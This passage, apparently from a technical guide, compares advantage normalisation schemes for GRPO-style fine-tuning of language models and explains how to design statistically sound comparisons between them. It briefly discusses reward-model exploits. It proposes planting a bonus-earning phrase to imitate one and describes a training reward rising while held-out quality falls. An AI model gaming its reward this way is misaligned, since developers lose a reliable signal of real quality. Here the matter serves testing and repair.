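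That may explain part of the result, but probably not all of it, because small models often settled for correct formatting alone even in the main runs, which didn't divide by the SD. Dividing by the SD still matters for preference fine-tuning, where developers often add small rewards for format or style. When the responses in a group tie on everything else, the division makes such a reward the whole training signal.

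### Whether the update still follows the average reward

Dividing by the group's SD can also change which behaviour training favours for a single prompt. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing training problems, proves this with a small counterexample.

A policy has three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and currently gives each a probability of one third. Its parameters are three scores (logits), one per response, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The average reward is 4/3. The gradient of the average reward with respect to each logit is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and that average, which gives

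$$\tfrac{1}{9}(-4,\ -1,\ 5)$$

So the middle response should become slightly less likely, because its reward of 1 is below the average.

Now let GRPO sample two responses at a time, so that the advantages are 1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ. The middle response wins against the worst one as often as it loses to the best one, so its wins and losses cancel. The average update is

$$\tfrac{1}{9}(-2,\ 0,\ 2)$$

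and no rescaling can turn this into the correct gradient.

The error is modest here, since the two directions are about 11 degrees apart. If the best reward were 30 instead of 3, the angle would be 28 degrees, and with three equally likely responses and groups of two it can't exceed 30 degrees. The counterexample also assumes that the rewards are accurate. If the reward of 30 were a scoring error, a developer would prefer the update that doesn't depend on its size.

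When rewards are 0 or 1, the scaling doesn't change the direction of the expected update for each prompt. The average gradient of the right answers points towards higher accuracy and that of the wrong answers points in exactly the opposite direction, so any positive weight on right answers and negative weight on wrong ones pushes towards higher accuracy. Yang, Du and colleagues prove that, with these rewards, the expected GRPO update is a positive multiple of the gradient of expected accuracy.

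But that multiple differs between prompts, so the combined update for a batch can still change direction. With groups of eight, their formula gives a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time 25% more weight than one it solves half the time. The extra weight approaches 43% for very hard or very easy prompts. Weights can differ much more when rewards are graded and the rewards within some groups are nearly equal.

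### The case for keeping a scale

Without a scale, prompts with widely spread rewards dominate training. This may be right if the spread reflects real differences in quality, but the spread may also reflect how the reward model or judge scores that kind of prompt. The problem is more serious when a run mixes several kinds of reward. If a judge grades writing from 1 to 10 and a rule scores mathematics as 0 or 1, rewards can differ by 9 for writing but only by 1 for mathematics, and there is no reason for writing to count nine times as much.

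Li, Zhang and colleagues accept that normalisation helps when the rewards are reliable. Their noise model can make this more precise, with one further assumption. Suppose that improving the responses to any prompt pushes the parameters in roughly the same direction, and that quality is equally strongly related to that direction for every prompt. If true quality has an SD of $v$, the useful part of a prompt's update is proportional to $v$, and its squared noise is proportional to $v^2 + \tau^2$. The ratio of the useful part to the noise in the whole batch is highest when each prompt's centred rewards are multiplied by a weight proportional to

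$$\frac{v}{v^2 + \tau^2}$$

The table compares this weight with GRPO's, for errors with an SD of 0.1. All weights are relative to the first prompt.

| SD of true quality | Best weight | GRPO's weight | Weight without a scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 1.0 |

If the rewards had no errors, the best weight would be $1/v$, which dividing by the SD gives. With errors, GRPO gives the most weight to the prompts where the rewards are least informative. Dropping the scale avoids that but gives too little weight to the prompts in the middle. Setting a floor of 0.2 for the SD would give the last three prompts a weight of about 2.5, which is close to the best value for two of them. However, a floor does not correct an SD that an extreme reward has made too large.

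### One scale for the whole batch

A method can also subtract each group's mean and then divide by a single SD computed over the whole batch. The groups with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 then keep their tenfold difference in advantages, and the units of the reward no longer matter. Within a batch, the advantages differ from Dr. GRPO's only by a common factor. REINFORCE++, another algorithm without a value model, uses a batch-wide scale.

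Computing the SD before subtracting the group means would make the advantages too small, because rewards vary more across a dataset than within a group. In the RoVR-GSPO contamination test they varied seven times as much, so the advantages would be too small by the same factor.

Pooling spreads the effect of an extreme reward over the whole batch, whereas ordinary GRPO confines it to one group. In the batch with 63 clean groups and one copy of the example group, the extreme reward raises the pooled SD from 0.229 to 0.395. This shrinks every clean group's advantages by 42%, while the extreme response gets an advantage of 17.3. If the extreme reward were 90, the clean groups' advantages would be only 6% of their normal size.

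A robust pooled scale, such as the median of the 64 group SDs (0.229 here), avoids this because one bad group barely changes it. The extreme response's advantage then needs a separate limit, and the choice of centre becomes important. With the mean as the centre, the seven ordinary advantages run from −5.6 to −2.9, so clipping at ±3 would set nearly all of them to −3. With the median as the centre, they run from −1.53 to 1.09, exactly as in the clean group, and the clip affects only the extreme response.

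In theory, this combination avoids both problems with the SD, because neither an extreme reward nor a near-tie in one group can change the scale much. It assumes that prompts have similar spreads, so a run that mixes several kinds of reward needs a separate scale for each. With right-or-wrong rewards, subtracting the median would still give most responses an advantage of zero. None of the training experiments described here tested this combination.

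### Ranks and pairwise wins

Using ranks discards even the relative sizes of the differences between rewards. *GOPO* (2026) trains on reward-model scores for tasks without checkable answers. It gives the best response in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly between them. In a group of eight, neighbouring advantages differ by 0.57. The paper claims that using only the order of the rewards improves on GRPO for such tasks.

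*RankBuffer* (2026) ranks responses to open-ended prompts using a stored set of earlier responses to each prompt. It converts the ranks to evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1, adds a small reward for correct format, and then applies GRPO's normalisation. Dividing by the SD is nearly redundant because evenly spaced ranks always have the same SD in a group of a given size.

Counting pairwise wins gives the same numbers. If a response beats $q$ of the other $G-1$, its wins minus its losses, divided by $G-1$, are

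$$\frac{q - (G-1-q)}{G-1} = -1 + \frac{2q}{G-1}$$

which is exactly *RankBuffer*'s formula for the reward. The two approaches differ only when there are ties, or when a judge compares responses directly and its verdicts form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

With ranks, the size of the extreme reward has no effect. The responses in the example group and its clean version are in the same order, so they get the same advantages. The extreme response accounts for 29% of the group's total squared advantage, as the best of eight always does under this rule, compared with 87% under GRPO.

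But ranks amplify noise even more than dividing by the SD does. Rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 again get the same advantages as 0, 0.5 and 1. If one response in a group is clearly better than seven near-identical ones, dividing by the SD keeps the differences among the seven small, whereas ranking spreads their advantages from −2 to 1.43 on the basis of noise. Breaking exact ties arbitrarily could also give one of seven equally wrong answers an advantage of −2 and another 1.43. Giving tied responses their average rank prevents this.

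*GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, argues that GRPO depends on the reward model ranking the responses in a group correctly, and that any reversal in the order misleads the policy. The size of the resulting error depends on the scale. If the reward model wrongly puts one response 0.01 above another, the unscaled advantages are wrong by about that much, while *GOPO*'s are wrong by at least 0.57 in a group of eight. Ranks therefore work well when the reward model orders responses well but gives some of them extreme scores, and badly when its judgements are noisy.

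Ranks also change the goal of training. On average, the update makes the policy more likely to produce a response that beats one drawn from the policy before the update. In the earlier example, one way of answering always scores 1 above the centre, while another scores 10 above it a fifth of the time and at the centre otherwise. The first wins 80% of direct comparisons, so ranks favour it, although the second scores twice as far above the centre on average. Like the smooth map, ranks protect against occasional exploits but also discourage responses that are only occasionally excellent.

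Reward models trained with the logistic loss allow a compromise, because two responses' scores imply the probability that one beats the other. For each other response in the group, a developer can replace the 1 for a win or −1 for a loss with the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, then average these values. The last row of the table shows the result.

| Rule | Reward 0.9 | Reward 1.1 | Reward 1.3 | Reward 1.5 | Reward 9.0 |
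|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, group SD | −0.49 | −0.42 | −0.34 | −0.26 | 2.64 |
| Mean, no scale | −1.28 | −1.08 | −0.88 | −0.68 | 6.83 |
| Mean, SD of the batch | −3.23 | −2.72 | −2.21 | −1.71 | 17.3 |
| Median, median of the group SDs, clipped at ±3 | −1.53 | −0.65 | 0.22 | 1.09 | 3.00 |
| Ranks from −2 to 2 | −2.00 | −0.86 | 0.29 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| Average win probability minus loss probability | −0.29 | −0.19 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

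The first three rows differ only by a common factor, and in each the extreme response's advantage is about 11 times the gap between the advantages for 0.9 and 1.5. With win probabilities, it is 3.4 times the gap, and the gap is still 88% of its size in the clean group under the same rule. Advantages under this rule never exceed 1 and always sum to zero. Rewards that are nearly tied also get small advantages, with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 getting about a tenth of the advantages that 0, 0.5 and 1 get.

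Dividing these values by the group's SD would amplify noise again, so it is better to adjust their size with a fixed multiplier. The method also assumes that the reward model's score gaps can be interpreted as its loss function defines them. A judge's grades have no such interpretation, and if a reward model's scores were ten times too spread out, the probabilities would be close to ranks again.

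## Running a comparison that can decide between them

Most published comparisons changed several things at once. MC-GRPO changed the centre, the scale and the number of rollouts, and RoVR-GSPO also changed the probability ratios. A small team can get a clearer answer for its own reward by varying the centre, the scale and the limit on advantages separately.

### Twelve combinations, ten arms

Two centres (mean, median), three scales (none, SD, MAD with a floor) and a limit that is either absent or set at ±3 make twelve combinations. For "no scale", dividing every group by the same constant, such as the typical SD within a group, is better than leaving the rewards undivided. This only multiplies all the advantages in a run by the same factor, and it makes a limit of ±3 mean about the same in every arm.

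The table shows what each combination does to the example group, with 0.229 as the constant. The gap is the difference in advantage between rewards of 0.9 and 1.5.

| Centre | Scale | Gap, no limit | Extreme response, no limit | Gap, limit ±3 | Extreme response, limit ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Constant | 2.62 | 29.8 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Mean | SD | 0.23 | 2.64 | 0.23 | 2.64 |
| Mean | MAD | 2.02 | 23.0 | 0.72 | 3.00 |
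| Median | Constant | 2.62 | 33.8 | 2.62 | 3.00 |
| Median | SD | 0.23 | 3.00 | 0.23 | 3.00 |
| Median | MAD | 2.02 | 26.1 | 2.02 | 3.00 |

When the scale is the SD, a limit of 3 has practically no effect in groups of eight, so two combinations are removed and ten arms remain. The "SD" in the median rows is the ordinary SD around the mean. If it were the distance from the median, as in GAPO, changing the centre would also change the scale.

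The effect of the limit depends on the centre. With a constant or pooled scale, the limit removes no contrast around the median but nearly all of it around the mean. A team that tested the limit only with the mean might conclude that limits are harmful. In runs with many extreme rewards, the effect of the centre therefore has to be interpreted separately for each scale.

A team can compute all of this on saved groups before training. Eight training arms are then enough: the six combinations with a limit, plus the median with the constant and the median with the MAD, both without a limit.

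### Keeping the arms comparable

Changing how advantages are scaled changes their average size, and therefore how far each update moves the model (the effective learning rate). If the MAD arm performs better, the reason could be larger updates rather than better contrast between responses.

AdamW removes part of this problem. *CreditFilter* (2026) proves that multiplying every gradient in a run by the same constant leaves Adam's updates unchanged, as long as gradient-norm clipping never acts and the small constant in the optimiser's denominator is negligible. The proof does not cover a factor that changes during the run. For a constant gradient that becomes $k$ times larger after $t_0$ updates, the paper gives the size of the step $n$ updates later, relative to a run without the change:

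$$F_n = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,a_1}{\sqrt{1 + (k^2-1)\,a_2}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{1-\beta_j^{\,n}}{1-\beta_j^{\,t_0+n}}$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly Adam forgets old gradients and old squared gradients. With the common values of 0.9 and 0.999, a tenfold increase in gradient size late in a long run makes the steps about five times as large within 20 updates and still three times as large after 100. Switching the normalisation mid-run therefore tests the effect of a burst of large steps as well as that of the new formula. Every arm should start from the same checkpoint with a fresh optimiser.

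Matching the root-mean-square (RMS) advantage equalises the arms with the least compute. The experimenter computes every arm's advantages on the same few thousand saved groups, then multiplies each arm's advantages by a constant that brings their RMS to 1, which is GRPO's value when the rewards in a group differ. This also keeps the balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

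The groups used for matching should not contain extreme rewards. In the batch with 63 clean groups and one copy of the example group, the MAD without a limit gives an RMS of 1.39, compared with 0.77 for the clean groups alone. Matching on the whole batch would shrink the clean groups' advantages to 56% of their intended size.

Arms that are matched at the start may not stay matched, because a model's responses to a prompt may become more alike as it improves. The advantages then shrink in the arms that scale by a constant but not in those that scale by the SD. The learning rate is therefore worth retuning for the two or three best arms.

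*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three scales: the group's SD, the SD of the whole mini-batch, and no division at all. It kept the mean as the centre and used right-or-wrong rewards. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, testing each scale at five learning rates, with three seeds per setting, took 45 runs. Although the main results use the learning rate that suited the undivided version best, the group SD still scored higher, by 87.1% to 84.2% on the harder problems from GSM8K and by 58.3% to 54.1% on easy competition problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 68% of its training prompts, the three versions ended within 0.7 points of each other.

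The result for the smaller model conflicts with the preference runs by Li, Zhang and colleagues, where dropping the SD helped. The effect is also surprisingly large, given how little dividing by the SD can reweight prompts in groups of eight with right-or-wrong rewards. The best scale evidently depends on the reward and the model, so a result on maths problems is a poor substitute for a test on the team's own reward.

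The remaining confounds are easier to remove:

- **Rollouts.** Every arm should sample eight responses and use all eight. MC-GRPO's extra rollout gives the median more data than the mean.
- **Dropped responses.** If software drops one response of nine and averages over the rest, each remaining response counts 12.5% more. Responses with zero advantage should stay in the average.
- **Resampling.** Some recipes replace groups that carry no signal. The rule should depend on the raw rewards, or the median and MAD arms will see different prompts from the others.
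- **Everything else.** Prompt order, the treatment of response length, and the number of updates per batch should be identical.

### Rewards with planted errors

The main runs need a reward model trained on preferences, because it is the most likely source of extreme scores. Runs with a judge that grades from 1 to 10 add tied scores, and runs with a verifiable reward serve as a control.

The control may still show small differences. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, training optimises the success rate $p$ itself when the SD is left out, but an arcsine transform of $p$ when advantages are divided by the SD, which gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. A large difference between median and mean on the control would more likely come from how the median treats ties than from robustness.

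The comparison should use each reward twice, once unchanged and once with extreme values added. Plesner and colleagues used a good design for this, corrupting only the training reward and scoring the trained models with the error-free tests. The software could select each response with a fixed probability and shift its reward up or down, with equal chance, by 20 times the typical SD within a group. When advantages are divided by the group's SD, one such shift in a group of eight leaves about 15% of the clean contrast among the other seven responses.

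If each reward has a 2% chance of being altered, about 15% of the groups contain an altered reward, and GRPO loses roughly an eighth of its contrast overall, which training may tolerate. If the chance is 10%, 57% of the groups contain an altered reward.

The first runs should therefore use only ordinary GRPO, some with no added extremes and some with 10%. If the held-out scores are nearly the same, the team can probably stop there, because its training is not sensitive to random extremes. Otherwise, the full comparison is worth running.

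Random errors are the easier case. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time a prompt came up, and they note that this doesn't model a verifier's persistent blind spots. A reward model's exploits are also persistent, so to imitate one, the team can pick a harmless phrase that appears in about 1% of responses and add the bonus whenever it appears. The share of responses with the phrase then shows how fast each arm learns the exploit, though none of the arms should be expected to prevent this.

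### What to measure

Training reward can't settle the comparison, because it can stay flat while answers get worse. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a search agent whose reward held at about 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. For preference training, the main measure should be people's choices between the two arms' responses to new prompts, or scores from a stronger reward model that was not used in training and has a different base model. Distinguishing a true win rate of 54% from 50% with 80% power takes about 1,200 comparisons.

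*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) compares ways of computing advantages for programming tasks, starting from the same checkpoint. It measures single-attempt accuracy, success within 100 attempts, accuracy on a kind of task absent from training, and speed of learning. These measures are worth copying. Success within 100 attempts matters here because a method that discards rare successes could raise single-attempt accuracy while narrowing what the model can do.

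All arms need the same evaluation script. Verma reports a model that scored 16.7 points above its starting point when it always chose the most likely token, but 23.6 points below it when it reasoned at length first. The checkpoint should also be fixed in advance, since picking each run's best checkpoint favours runs with more evaluations.

During training, the log should include:

- the gradient norm before clipping, and the share of updates that the clipping shortened
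- the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the policy has drifted
- the clean contrast
- the share of groups at the floor and the share of advantages at the limit

With planted errors, the software has a record of which rewards it altered and their original values, so it can compute the clean contrast exactly, without guessing which responses are ordinary. Most of these numbers can also be predicted from the saved groups for the first updates, so a mismatch probably means a bug.

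Plotting the held-out score against the KL divergence gives another check on the learning rate. If one arm is ahead at step 200 but the two curves coincide on this plot, that arm has mainly moved further along the same curve.

### Defining "more stable" in advance

Papers use "stable" to mean several different things, and a team that chooses its measure after seeing the results can usually find one that favours its method. The gradient norm is especially misleading because halving every advantage halves the reward part of the gradient, even though with AdamW the model may train exactly as before. A fairer measure is the 99th percentile of a run's gradient norms divided by their median.

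Stability should count only among arms that reach a minimum held-out score, because a run that learns nothing can also be stable. In the tests of GAPO's window size, for example, the steadiest run was less accurate than the default.

One workable measure of stability is the share of runs that fail, where a run fails if its final held-out score is more than 5 points below its own best. Another is the SD of final scores between seeds. It takes roughly 17 to 20 runs per arm to distinguish a failure rate of 50% from one of 10%, or to show that a method halves the SD between seeds. Three runs per arm are enough to describe what happened, but not to claim that one method is more stable.

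### Test items and seeds

The result of a comparison depends partly on which problems are in the test set and partly on the training seed. A larger test set reduces only the first source of chance, and more training runs reduce only the second.

For independent test sets, the number of items per arm for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

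where $p$ is the accuracy and $\Delta$ the difference to detect. Near 80% accuracy, detecting 2 points takes about 6,300 items per arm, almost five times the size of GSM8K's test set.

Scoring both arms on the same items reduces the number needed, because only items on which the arms disagree are informative. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the items, detecting a difference of $\Delta$ takes about $7.84\,d/\Delta^2$ items, which is 1,960 when $d$ is 10% and $\Delta$ is 2 points. At that rate of disagreement, GSM8K's 1,319 problems are enough to detect a difference of about 2.4 points.

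Scores on small competition sets are much noisier. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) evaluated the same trained models in four rounds, and their scores had an SD of 6 to 8 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, compared with at most 0.6 on the larger MATH set.

As Verma explains, the formula for the number of seeds is similar. If $\sigma$ is the SD of the final score across seeds, each arm needs about $(1.96+0.84)^2 \cdot 2\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ runs.

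| SD between seeds | To detect 3 points | To detect 2 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 16 | 63 |
| 5.0 | 44 | 99 | 393 |

The formula is for a known $\sigma$. If the team must estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs, each arm needs one or two extra.

Recent measurements mostly fall in the first three rows. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO three times and found an SD of 0.4 points on 500 mathematics problems and 1.4 on AIME 2024. For programming, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports SDs of 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and less than 0.5 for larger ones. *DAGent* (2026), which trains research agents, reports SDs of less than 1.6.

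How much scores vary also depends on the size of the test set. In *SD-Search* (2026), five seeds gave SDs of 0.6 to 1.0 points on sets of more than 3,000 questions, but 2.2 to 2.8 on a set of 125. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found an SD of 0.2 points for one model's average over four benchmarks, though its AIME score varied by 5.1.

The SD can also be much larger, and Verma puts it at about 5 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, calculates that it would need about 40 seeds per arm to detect a 3.2-point difference, which implies a similar SD. A team should therefore measure its own $\sigma$ by running the GRPO baseline about five times, although an SD estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third.

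If the SD across seeds is 1 to 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes roughly five to ten seeds per arm. The usual three are enough only if the SD is below about 0.9 points.

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows that a result from one seed can mislead. Its method, a variant of GRPO, beat GRPO by 1.0 point in single-attempt accuracy with the main experiment's seed, but lost by 0.1 and 0.5 points with two others. In the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, it beat GRPO with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

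Averaging several late checkpoints reduces $\sigma$ with little extra compute. In the 7-billion-parameter runs by Ge and colleagues, the SD between seeds was about 1.8 points at a single late checkpoint and 0.6 for the average of the last three. Averaging three independent readings would reduce the SD only to about 1.0, so the 0.6 is probably low by chance. Even an SD of 1.0 would cut the seeds needed to detect a 2-point difference from 13 to 4.

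Pooling answers across seeds can't replace running more seeds. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, reports a p-value of 0.00027 from 21,342 pooled answers, but those answers come from only two seeds. It cautions that two runs give an indication of variance but don't show a distribution. It is safer to compute one difference per seed, between arms that saw the same prompts in the same order, and test whether those differences average to zero.

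In the crossed design, each run counts towards several comparisons. Running eight arms with and without planted errors, using three seeds for each combination, takes 48 runs. Without planted errors, the six limited arms provide nine runs with each centre. That is enough to detect a 2-point effect of the centre if the SD between seeds is 1.5 and the effect is similar for all scales. The best arm and GRPO can then be run with more seeds and tested on the other two rewards.

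Plesner and colleagues needed about 64 H100 GPU-hours for each run with an 8-billion-parameter model, so 48 runs would take about 3,100 GPU-hours. Runs with a model of 1 or 2 billion parameters should need far fewer, but the team would then have to confirm the winning method at the model size it plans to use.

A difference that isn't significant doesn't show that two arms are equally good. To claim that a simpler method is good enough, the team should choose a margin in advance, say 1 point, and check that the whole confidence interval for the drop in score lies within that margin.

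### From symptom to first change

A team that can't run the full comparison can start with its logs. In the table below, the rows on identical rewards and on a rising reward with a falling held-out score are based on Verma's advice.

| Symptom | First change to try |
|---|---|
| Most extreme rewards come from parser failures, cut-off answers or penalties | Fix the reward and keep the normalisation |
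| Extreme rewards are common, the clean contrast is low, and a second scorer disagrees with the extremes | Median, MAD with a floor, advantages limited to ±3 |
| The second scorer confirms the extremes | Keep the mean and SD |
| Groups with nearly equal rewards get large advantages, and rescoring changes their order | Put a floor under the SD, or divide by a constant |
| The MAD is at its floor in most groups | Replace the MAD with a constant scale |
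| Gradient norms spike after the team drops the scale | Centre on the median and limit the advantages |
| Rewards are only right or wrong | Keep the mean, with the SD or a constant, and don't use the MAD |
| All rewards are identical in many groups, and the held-out score is flat | Change the prompts or the reward, because no normalisation can create a signal |
| The training reward rises while the held-out score falls | Stop, read the highest-scoring responses and repair the reward model |
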